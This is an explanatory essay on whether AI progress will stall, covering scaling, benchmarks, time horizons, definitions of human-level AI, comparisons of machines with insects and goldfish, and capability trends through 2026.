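# Will AI progress stall, and would the century then be technologically mediocre?

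## What is the forecast, and what would make it true or false?

The forecast of a technologically mediocre century is that machine intelligence will stay far below the human level for decades or centuries, and that the 21st century as a whole will bring only modest technological change. Such a century could still produce inventions, but technology would change no faster than in recent decades, and no new general-purpose technology (one that spreads into most industries and changes how they work) would arrive on the scale of electricity.

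The forecast makes two claims, that artificial intelligence (AI) will stay below the human level this century and that the rest of technology will be unremarkable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made both in his essay *The Singularity Is Far*, where he guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away and added that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed. Neither claim implies the other. For example, AI could stall while cheap fusion power transformed the economy. The two claims are also less likely to be true together than either is alone. Someone who gives AI a 60% chance of staying below the human level, and the rest of technology a 70% chance of being unremarkable if it does, must give the whole forecast a 42% chance.

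### Four claims about AI

The half about AI contains four claims that people often run together:

1. Progress stops. For a period of years the best systems gain little or no general capability (a stall, or plateau).
2. Progress slows. Systems keep improving, but at a clearly lower rate than before.
3. Progress continues, but AI stays below the human level for decades, to 2050 at least.
4. AI reaches a high level and changes the world little.

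Suppose that models improve half as fast from 2027 on and reach human level in 2045, but most hospitals, courts and building firms still work in 2050 much as they do now. The claims that progress slows and that AI changes little by 2050 would then be true, but the claims that progress stops and that AI stays below human level until 2050 would be false.

Real forecasts also differ in which event they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when people put it to use, and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. (Language models drafted most of that text, for the research institute RAND, and the authors checked it.) Computer scientists mostly forecast the first date, and economists the third. A prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030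 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both come true. Job losses can also be considerable while AI progress slows. This happens in one of the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), because adoption continues.

Public debate most often confuses a slowdown in AI progress with a stop. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes a story common among journalists and academics that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had shown that progress was more or less over. Over 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033, a delay of a little over two years rather than a halt. According to Wiblin, even the long-standing sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun now expect AI that could replicate a human worker in about ten years, so their views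 give little support to the claim that AI will stay below the human level for decades.

### How developers make and improve a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter or weight. Programmers start with arbitrary weights and run data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. They do not write the final values themselves.

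The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers found that prediction improves in a regular way as they use more compute (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations), more data and larger networks. Improving models like this is called scaling, and the regularities are scaling laws. In simplified form:

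error ≈ E + k / C^a

Here C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If a is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about a fifth, and cutting it by another fifth requires another tenfold increase. Progress through scaling alone therefore needs exponentially growing inputs. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) report that training compute for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. They also warn that scaling laws are patterns in past data with only partial theoretical backing. A lower prediction error also does not guarantee a more useful model.

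Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Sometimes people score the answers. In mathematics and code, where the method has worked best, the score can come from an automatic check. The method is inefficient because an attempt may run to hundreds of pages and produce only one result, right or wrong, without showing where the reasoning failed. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of training may use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training.

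Developers can also use more compute while the model works on a task, known as inference compute. This lets the model write out intermediate steps, check them and try again before it answers. Drawing on Ord's analysis, Wiblin attributes more than two thirds of the gains of the first reasoning models to this extra working time. The cost of inference compute recurs with every question, unlike the cost of training.

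Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved roughly every eight months, according to the estimate that Hobbs and colleagues use. On the same measure, better methods account for between 5% and 40% of the total gains, and larger inputs account for the rest. The range is wide partly because some methods help only in large models, which makes the effects of methods and inputs hard to separate.

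These routes could stop yielding gains at different times. A decline in the returns to pre-training is therefore evidence for a slowdown, but only weak evidence for a stall while reinforcement learning, inference compute and better algorithms still yield gains. Wiblin observes that companies have so far scaled one thing until the returns fell and then found another, but he does not claim to know that they will find the next one. Government policy or a collapse in investment could also cause a stall.

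### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, often with a human score for comparison. That score can come from different groups of people. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, it comes from crowd workers. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, it represents the 95th percentile of exam candidates. Scoring "better than humans" is therefore a much smaller achievement on HellaSwag than on MMLU.

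High scores can also mislead because the test questions may have leaked into the training data, and even a clean test leaves out much of what makes real work hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting difference between test results and practical use an "evaluation gap". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a deeper objection from the AI researcher François Chollet: benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, so a high score need not show any general ability to reason.

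A time horizon is meant to be a more meaningful measure of capability than a percentage score. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, which take from a few minutes to many hours, and run the model on the same tasks. They fit a curve to the model's success rate against the human time and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes, or work on it all day and fail.

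A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The research organisation METR put GPT-5's horizon on software tasks at 137 minutes for 50% success but 26 minutes for 80%. By February 2026, METR's best figure at 50% had reached 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science, which cautions that the figure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply equal autonomy elsewhere. Part of the growth came from giving models far more inference compute, so much that some agents cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

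### What counts as human level

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Many forecasters call this AGI, a term that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Neither term has an agreed threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that in AI companies' definitions, a comparison with "humans" might mean the best person at each task, a random person or the average. The comparison might also cover all tasks, most or only some.

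OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. A demanding definition used in some forecasting models requires AI to match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, regardless of economic value. It divides cognition into ten domains and scores each with adapted psychological tests. GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. The OECD's scale covers handling objects and acting as a robot as well as intellectual work.

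*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the idea of "human-level" AI, arguing that people differ too much to serve as a standard and that human competence is itself fitted to a narrow range of tasks. These objections rule out "human level" as a mathematical property, but they are much weaker objections to using the term in forecasts. An employer doesn't need a theory of general intelligence to tell whether a system does an accountant's job.

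Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone who cites the later date as evidence for a mediocre century is relying on expectations about jobs and robots as well as intelligence.

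### Tests for 2030 and 2050

Each of the four claims excludes something that people could observe.

| Claim | Would count against it by 2030 | Would count against it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | Time horizons pass twice their value at the supposed start of the stall, in general computer use as well as in software | AI gains a broad ability it lacked in 2026, such as building up skill over months in a job |
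| Progress slows | The software horizon at 50% success passes 730 hours | AI reaches the human level in the 2030s |
| AI stays below the human level for decades | AI completes software projects of several weeks unaided, or automates more than half of AI research | AI does nearly all intellectual occupations as well as typical practitioners, in real employment |
| AI reaches a high level and changes little | Productivity grows clearly faster than in recent decades for several years, with industries that use AI in the lead | Such growth lasts a decade or more, or AI has reorganised most industries as electricity did |

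The test for a stall adapts a rule from Hobbs and colleagues, in which the time horizon doubles once more and then stays flat. Using evidence up to October 2025, the rule gave a horizon of four hours for software tasks in 2030. By February 2026, the month their paper appeared, METR had already measured 12 hours. Software ability therefore did not stall in late 2025, and a forecast of such a stall now needs a later starting date. The test also requires progress in computer use, because the paper still counts it as a stall if AI improves at code and mathematics but the gains do not spread.

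A slowdown has to be measured against a stated baseline. In METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months, but the Government Office for Science's figures show a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months. A return to seven months would be a slowdown from the recent pace but not from the longer trend. The longer trend is the fairer baseline, since the jump in inference compute may have been a one-off. At seven months per doubling, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 730 in the summer of 2029. If instead each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, which is how Hobbs and colleagues model a slowdown, it reaches only about 260 hours by mid-2030. A threshold of 730 hours for mid-2030 therefore falls between the two projections. Because 730 hours is also a calendar month, beyond which Hobbs and colleagues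 no longer trust the measure, the test for 2050 has to use human-level AI instead. They calculate that an unbroken trend could bring AI as capable as people across most or all abilities by 2037. If it arrived in 2048, that would be consistent with a slowdown but would still refute the claim that AI stays below the human level to 2050.

That claim is hard to refute by 2030 unless human-level AI arrives. The two observations in the table are adapted from Sarma and colleagues, who treat them as signs that long timelines need revising. These observations would make decades of sub-human AI much less likely, but wouldn't rule them out. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for either observation. A company could hand nearly all its coding to AI and advance no faster than before, because AI research involves much besides programming and further improvements get harder to find.

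Little change by 2030 would be only weak evidence that AI will never change much. Productivity gains from electric power in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, and a similar delay would put the main effects of today's AI between the 2040s and the 2060s. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may well be shorter. Flat productivity in 2050, after many years of human-level AI, would strongly support the claim that AI changes little. If human-level AI never arrives, that claim goes untested, and whether the century is mediocre depends on other technologies. A new energy source or a medical advance with effects as wide as electricity's would refute the forecast of a mediocre century even if AI had made no progress since 2026.

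## Are machines still at the level of an insect or a goldfish?

People who think human-level AI is far away often say today's machines are at the level of a simple animal, such as an insect, a goldfish or a rat. Even if that is right, a forecast that AI will stay at the level of a goldfish for decades could still be wrong, because it also assumes that machines can't cover the remaining distance to a human soon.

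The best-known rankings of machines against animals compare different things. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, ranked computers by how much brain tissue they could imitate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised a chart based on the same principle, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 buys alongside the levels he assigned to insect, mouse and human brains. Rodney Brooks, who in the 1980s built insect-like robots that linked sensing directly to action, compares behaviour. One of his yardsticks is a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compares understanding of the physical world. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it could reach the level of humans.

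### Moravec's ladder

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compared half a century of robots with living things. He likened the light-seeking machines of around 1950 to bacteria. Stanford University's Cart, which took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course in 1980, moved and reacted like a slug. The robots that mapped office corridors in the early 1990s had the brainpower of the tiniest fish or a middling insect. Moravec used the goldfish only as a measure of hardware, estimating that a personal computer of 1999 was too slow to do the work of its 0.1-gram brain.

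His estimates rest on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its function well and programmers have written software that does similar work. As he explained in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), the retina's processing circuits detect edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. A well-written program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection:

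1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

This equals 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The retina's circuits weigh about 0.02 grams, so a gram of nerve tissue corresponds to 50,000 MIPS. Moravec then assumed that the rest of the brain computes as much per gram as the retina.

The table applies his ratio to three brains. The last column compares them with one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The chip peaks at about a thousand trillion low-precision operations per second, or a billion MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction, though real programs run slower.

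| Brain | Approximate mass | Computing power by Moravec's ratio | Brains that one H100 would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.001 g | 50 MIPS | 20 million |
| Goldfish | 0.1 g | 5,000 MIPS | 200,000 |
| Human | 1,500 g | 75 million MIPS (Moravec rounded it to 100 million) | 13 |

No robot is 200,000 times as capable as a goldfish, so either that estimate of relative processing speed is badly wrong or processing speed doesn't predict behaviour well.

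The ratio is rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first put the human brain at one trillion operations per second, by counting switching events. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. His estimates for simpler animals also rose between his 2000 paper and the 2008 article, from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS for a guppy and from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS for a lizard.

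*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) also offers an independent check. The chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov the year before, evaluated moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures agree. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the agreement proves little.

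### Counting neurons and synapses

A different method starts from the parts of a brain. Joseph Carlsmith used it in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and guicost, in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, applied it to honeybees. The computer has to simulate the signals that cross the synapses (the connections between neurons) and the decision of each neuron whether to fire:

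computing power ≈ synapses × firings per second × FLOP per firing + neurons × FLOP per second for each neuron

Carlsmith allowed for 0.1 to 1 firings per second, 1 to 100 FLOP per firing at each synapse, and 100 to a million FLOP per second to model when each neuron fires. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the human brain 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. With those counts, the synapses need 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second and the neurons need 10^13 to 10^17, which is also Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is towards the lower end of that range.

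The methods disagree more for small brains. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. From these counts, guicost derived a central estimate of roughly 13 billion FLOP per second. Moravec's ratio by weight gives 50 million, less than a two-hundredth of that.

These errors matter less for a forecast than their size suggests, because computing power has grown exponentially. Moravec reported that the power available at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s. At that rate, a forecast based on an estimate that is a hundred times too low predicts the hardware less than seven years too early. The hardware now exists anyway. One H100 falls in the middle of Carlsmith's range for a human brain, and a hundred reach the top. Developers use far more than that to train a frontier model. So a lack of processing speed can't explain why machines still fail at things a goldfish does.

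### Why fast hardware did not bring animal-like robots

Moravec expected improvements in robots' behaviour to follow closely behind improvements in hardware, and he had some evidence. In the first decades of computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to build a coarse three-dimensional picture of a room. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like movement and perception possible. By 2000 he had moved the date to 2010, when he expected robots with lizard-like minds that could do almost any simple chore. He repeated that date in 2008. He expected mouse-like robots that could learn on the job to come next, then monkey-like ones, and human-level machines by 2040.

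The hardware came sooner than some people expected. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) acknowledges that its author had not accounted for graphics chips, which already provided a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500. By Moravec's ratio, that is equivalent to 40 grams of brain, somewhat more than a cat has, but no cat-like robots followed.

Moravec said in 2008 that it would count against his view if robots still lacked an animal's or person's skills after their computers had the power to match its whole brain. He thought scientists would then have to look for some ability that brains have and computers lack. A simpler explanation is that a fast computer still needs a suitable program, whereas evolution supplies animals with much of theirs. Moravec himself noted that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of all its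 neurons, so the insect hatches with its main skills in place. Engineers have to write the equivalent or find it by training, which takes far more compute than running the finished model, and Moravec's estimates covered only the compute for running it.

The economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on a related weakness in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If the speed of the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of AI, Hanson argued, laboratories could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. The suggestion is absurd because people also have to work out what the computers should do.

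Hardware was still necessary. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gives an example in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) in the 1980s, but machines became good at recognising objects only around 2012, after researchers had begun running these networks on graphics chips, which were fast enough to make the old method work. No comparable method existed for a general household robot.

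### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests fairly easily, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. People now call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two examples. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, though people find this hard to do in their heads. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but software didn't match them at that sort of task until the 2010s.

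Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Natural selection has improved sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. On this account, arithmetic feels hard because the brain is poorly suited to it, though it may be simple to engineer from scratch. The early researchers judged difficulty by how hard a task felt, so they took success at chess and algebra as a sign that sight and common sense would soon follow.

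If the paradox were a law, it would support half of the forecast of a mediocre century, because machines would get better at tests and office work while the physical economy stayed as it is. Narayanan argues that it isn't a law, because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find both kinds uninteresting and rarely discuss them. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and among those, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are bound to be negatively correlated.

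Robotics has proved difficult, but his objection removes the reason to expect that difficulty to last. Object recognition was once a standard example of the paradox but stopped being one within a few years. Narayanan warns that robotics could change just as suddenly, though he also doubts that machines will soon reason better than people in open-ended fields such as law and science.

### Honeybees against an image classifier

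Most claims about how machines compare with animals rest on impressions. The bee study by guicost, written during an internship at Open Philanthropy, compares machines and bees on nearly the same task, sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples.

The bee data come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then passed through a hole and faced four more pictures, each with a tube. Only the tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During three days of training, in which each bee earned about 80 rewards, the correct picture was identical to the sample. The experimenters then changed the task so that the correct picture was a different one from the same category. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing,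 and did as well as they had with identical pictures.

The machine in guicost's comparison was a small image classifier from 2019. It had to assign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to one of five categories after seeing one example of each, and it got 72.8% right. The bees would have scored about 55% with five options instead of four, by guicost's estimate. But they probably saw each picture at an effective resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels, and the two kinds of flower looked very alike, so the two performances are roughly comparable.

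The classifier needed about 20 million FLOP per picture. For the bee, guicost estimated 20 billion FLOP, a thousand times as much, by assuming that a third of its brain worked on the problem for five seconds.

Several of these figures are guesses, including the five seconds, and the brain estimate alone is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. The comparison also favours the machine, because its developers optimised it for this one task, while a bee uses the same tissue to judge distance and notice movement. A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* guessed that a fair correction would cut the factor from a thousand to about 20. The bees also learned something harder than the classifier did. They were trained only to match identical pictures, and they extended the rule to categories themselves.

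The study therefore refutes a simple version of the insect comparison. A small classifier from 2019 did one of the hardest visual tasks that anyone has taught bees, probably with less computation. This does not show that anyone can build an artificial bee. Another reader suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce in a drone by combining existing programs. Engineers could also try to copy an insect's brain neuron by neuron from its wiring diagram. According to the same reader, Logan Thrasher Collins, who has argued for such simulations, estimates that a nearly accurate copy of the fruit fly's brain might be about 20 years away.

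### Where animals are still ahead

A bee with a one-milligram brain can find flowers without being given a map and return to its hive. A fish can find food and escape predators for years without human maintenance. Robots in 2026 are much less independent outside places that people have prepared for them.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what machines cannot do. According to Brooks, no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Demonstrations of humanoid robots take place in rooms with wide, clear paths and no people. No robot can reliably help an old person get in and out of bed, wash or use the toilet. Food-delivery robots need one person to load the food, another to take it out, and a remote operator for emergencies. Brooks does not expect an AI system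 with a continuous existence like a mouse's before 2030, or a dog-like robot before 2048.

Brooks has unusual experience here, since a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But he is grading his own predictions, and he says in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does. His list of missing demonstrations is stronger evidence than his dates, because one convincing video from an ordinary home would refute an item on it.

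In July 2026 LeCun told the BBC that no robot yet understands the physical world as well as a rat does, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, a Croatian report of the interview. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he also said that month that we still lack domestic robots and cars that drive themselves everywhere. LeCun has raised about $1 billion for a company that develops an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in making this argument. But Brooks, who has no stake in that company, describes the same failures.

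Robots do better in controlled surroundings, where some do jobs that no animal can. Brooks says his current company's warehouse robots work across North America without remote operators. Waymo's taxis carried passengers in five large American cities in 2025, although its staff still intervene remotely, for instance to tell a car that a traffic light has lost power.

No animal can do what language models do, either. These models pass university examinations and summarise the news, and the best of them complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Ranking such a system below a rat requires leaving out language, mathematics and programming altogether.

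### One ladder or many

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the ladder of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities that vary independently. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, and observes that no scientific ranking exists. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. All species alive today have also been evolving for the same length of time, so today's fish are not an earlier stage of human evolution.

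AI's rank among animals depends almost entirely on the choice of test, which is a sound objection to calling it "goldfish-level". An H100 passed the goldfish in processing speed long ago. A small program can match flowers as well as a bee, but a rat crosses a cluttered room better than any robot. No animal comes close to machines in language.

Kelly goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. That doesn't follow, because an employer can still compare a machine with a person at a particular job. Kelly also wrote that he could find no measure on which AI was improving exponentially. METR has since found one in its time horizons, though only for a limited range of tasks.

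Even if the ladder were sound, though, and AI in 2026 were at the level of a goldfish, the gap could close within decades. A human brain weighs 15,000 times as much as a goldfish's, which is just under 14 doublings. If computing power doubled only every two years, as Moravec says it did before 1980, machines would close the gap in 28 years. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do so, but Moravec calculated in 2000 that the memory of large computers had grown as much in each decade as the largest nervous systems had in 100 million years. Memory is not intelligence, and he admitted that his way of equating bits with neurons was arbitrary. Still, predicting a wait of centuries from a low position on this ladder requires a separate reason to expect slow progress.

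The remaining part of the animal comparison is LeCun's claim that AI must master a cat's skills before it can match a person. If he is right, the poor state of robotics is evidence that human-level AI is far off, even for desk work. Narayanan similarly suggests that abstract reasoning may depend on the older abilities of animal brains, so that nobody can build it separately. The software results count against the strong form of this idea, since models now do long stretches of skilled intellectual work although no robot has a cat's grasp of its surroundings. The results are consistent with a weaker form, in which some intellectual work, such as running a laboratory or planning a building site, requires a physical understanding that text does not provide. The failures of robots matter directly for forecasts about automating all labour, because nursing, construction and cleaning make up much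 of it.

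## Is AI progress slowing down now?

By December 2026 no broad measure of AI capability showed a stall, and most showed faster progress since 2024 than before. It is less clear whether progress is still accelerating. Gains on tests carry over only partly to ordinary work, so a model's scores can rise quickly while its users see a much smaller benefit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model a capability C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve:

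expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch then fits C, D and s to all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

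| Best model at the time | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In Epoch's analysis of data to December 2025, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch calculation gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

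The pace has held since then. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the index rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives almost the same rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference between 14 and 16 points a year is too small to establish an acceleration, because Epoch's 90% interval for o1 alone is almost 3 points wide, or more than two months of progress.

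Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, gives the best model in late 2026 a still higher score, 174. But it puts GPT-4 at 122, about four points lower than in the table, so its scores come from a different edition of the index and are not exactly comparable with the table's.

### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's time horizons at 50% success have also grown quickly, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026.

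People quote very different doubling times for this series, mostly because they start it in different years. The long-run figure of seven months covers 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) published revised tasks and estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. That estimate is based on few models, since METR recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. Later estimates are about four months.

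In March 2026, after reviewing its modelling assumptions, METR also lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It had first published a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it sets the trend back by little more than a month.

Two independent checks support the trend more than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings are consistently too high or too low. The doubling time could change too if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

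The other check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly more difficult for the systems, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which probably made the speed-up of 2024 look larger than it was but can't explain the growth after that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months, or every 4.3 months if the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 20% too high.

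At 80% success, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of only about one hour, and Claude Mythos Preview about four. An employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised would care more about these lower figures, and might want 99% success. But the 80% horizon has also risen quickly, from 26 minutes for GPT-5 to about nine times that in less than a year.

From mid-2026, METR's time-horizon measure could no longer track the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of the existing tasks are that long, so the missing values for newer models are not a sign of a plateau. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are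 getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

### Hard benchmarks that lasted about a year

Researchers designed several benchmarks to remain difficult for years. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. The first version and the harder ARC-AGI-2 use puzzles made of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

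People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test was released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% in a different software setup, with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working memory. The model was the same in both setups, and only the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' results. The comparable scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

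FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch. According to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, models solved about 2% of them when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest to resist AI "for several years at least". Soon afterwards, OpenAI claimed 25% for its o3 model. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% 14 months later, in September 2026, and Epoch declared the set exhausted.

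Those two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable either. The first was on 50 problems and the second on 43, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected edition in June 2026. The starting score could be too low, since some early models may have lost marks for correct answers, but Astra still solved nearly every problem in the corrected set.

Faults of this kind are common and can raise or lower scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, as a good measure of coding ability. Its audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. It also found that, of 138 problems models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Scores on a benchmark with many faulty tests could plateau once models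 had solved all the other problems.

The choice of tests can also determine whether a new model looks like progress. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes Astra as performing about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general intelligence index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. After changing the index in early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead. So a single release, whether disappointing or impressive, is weak evidence about the trend.

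### Is the rate still rising?

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, tested four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizons. The pattern is as consistent with a faster but constant rate as with a rate that keeps increasing.

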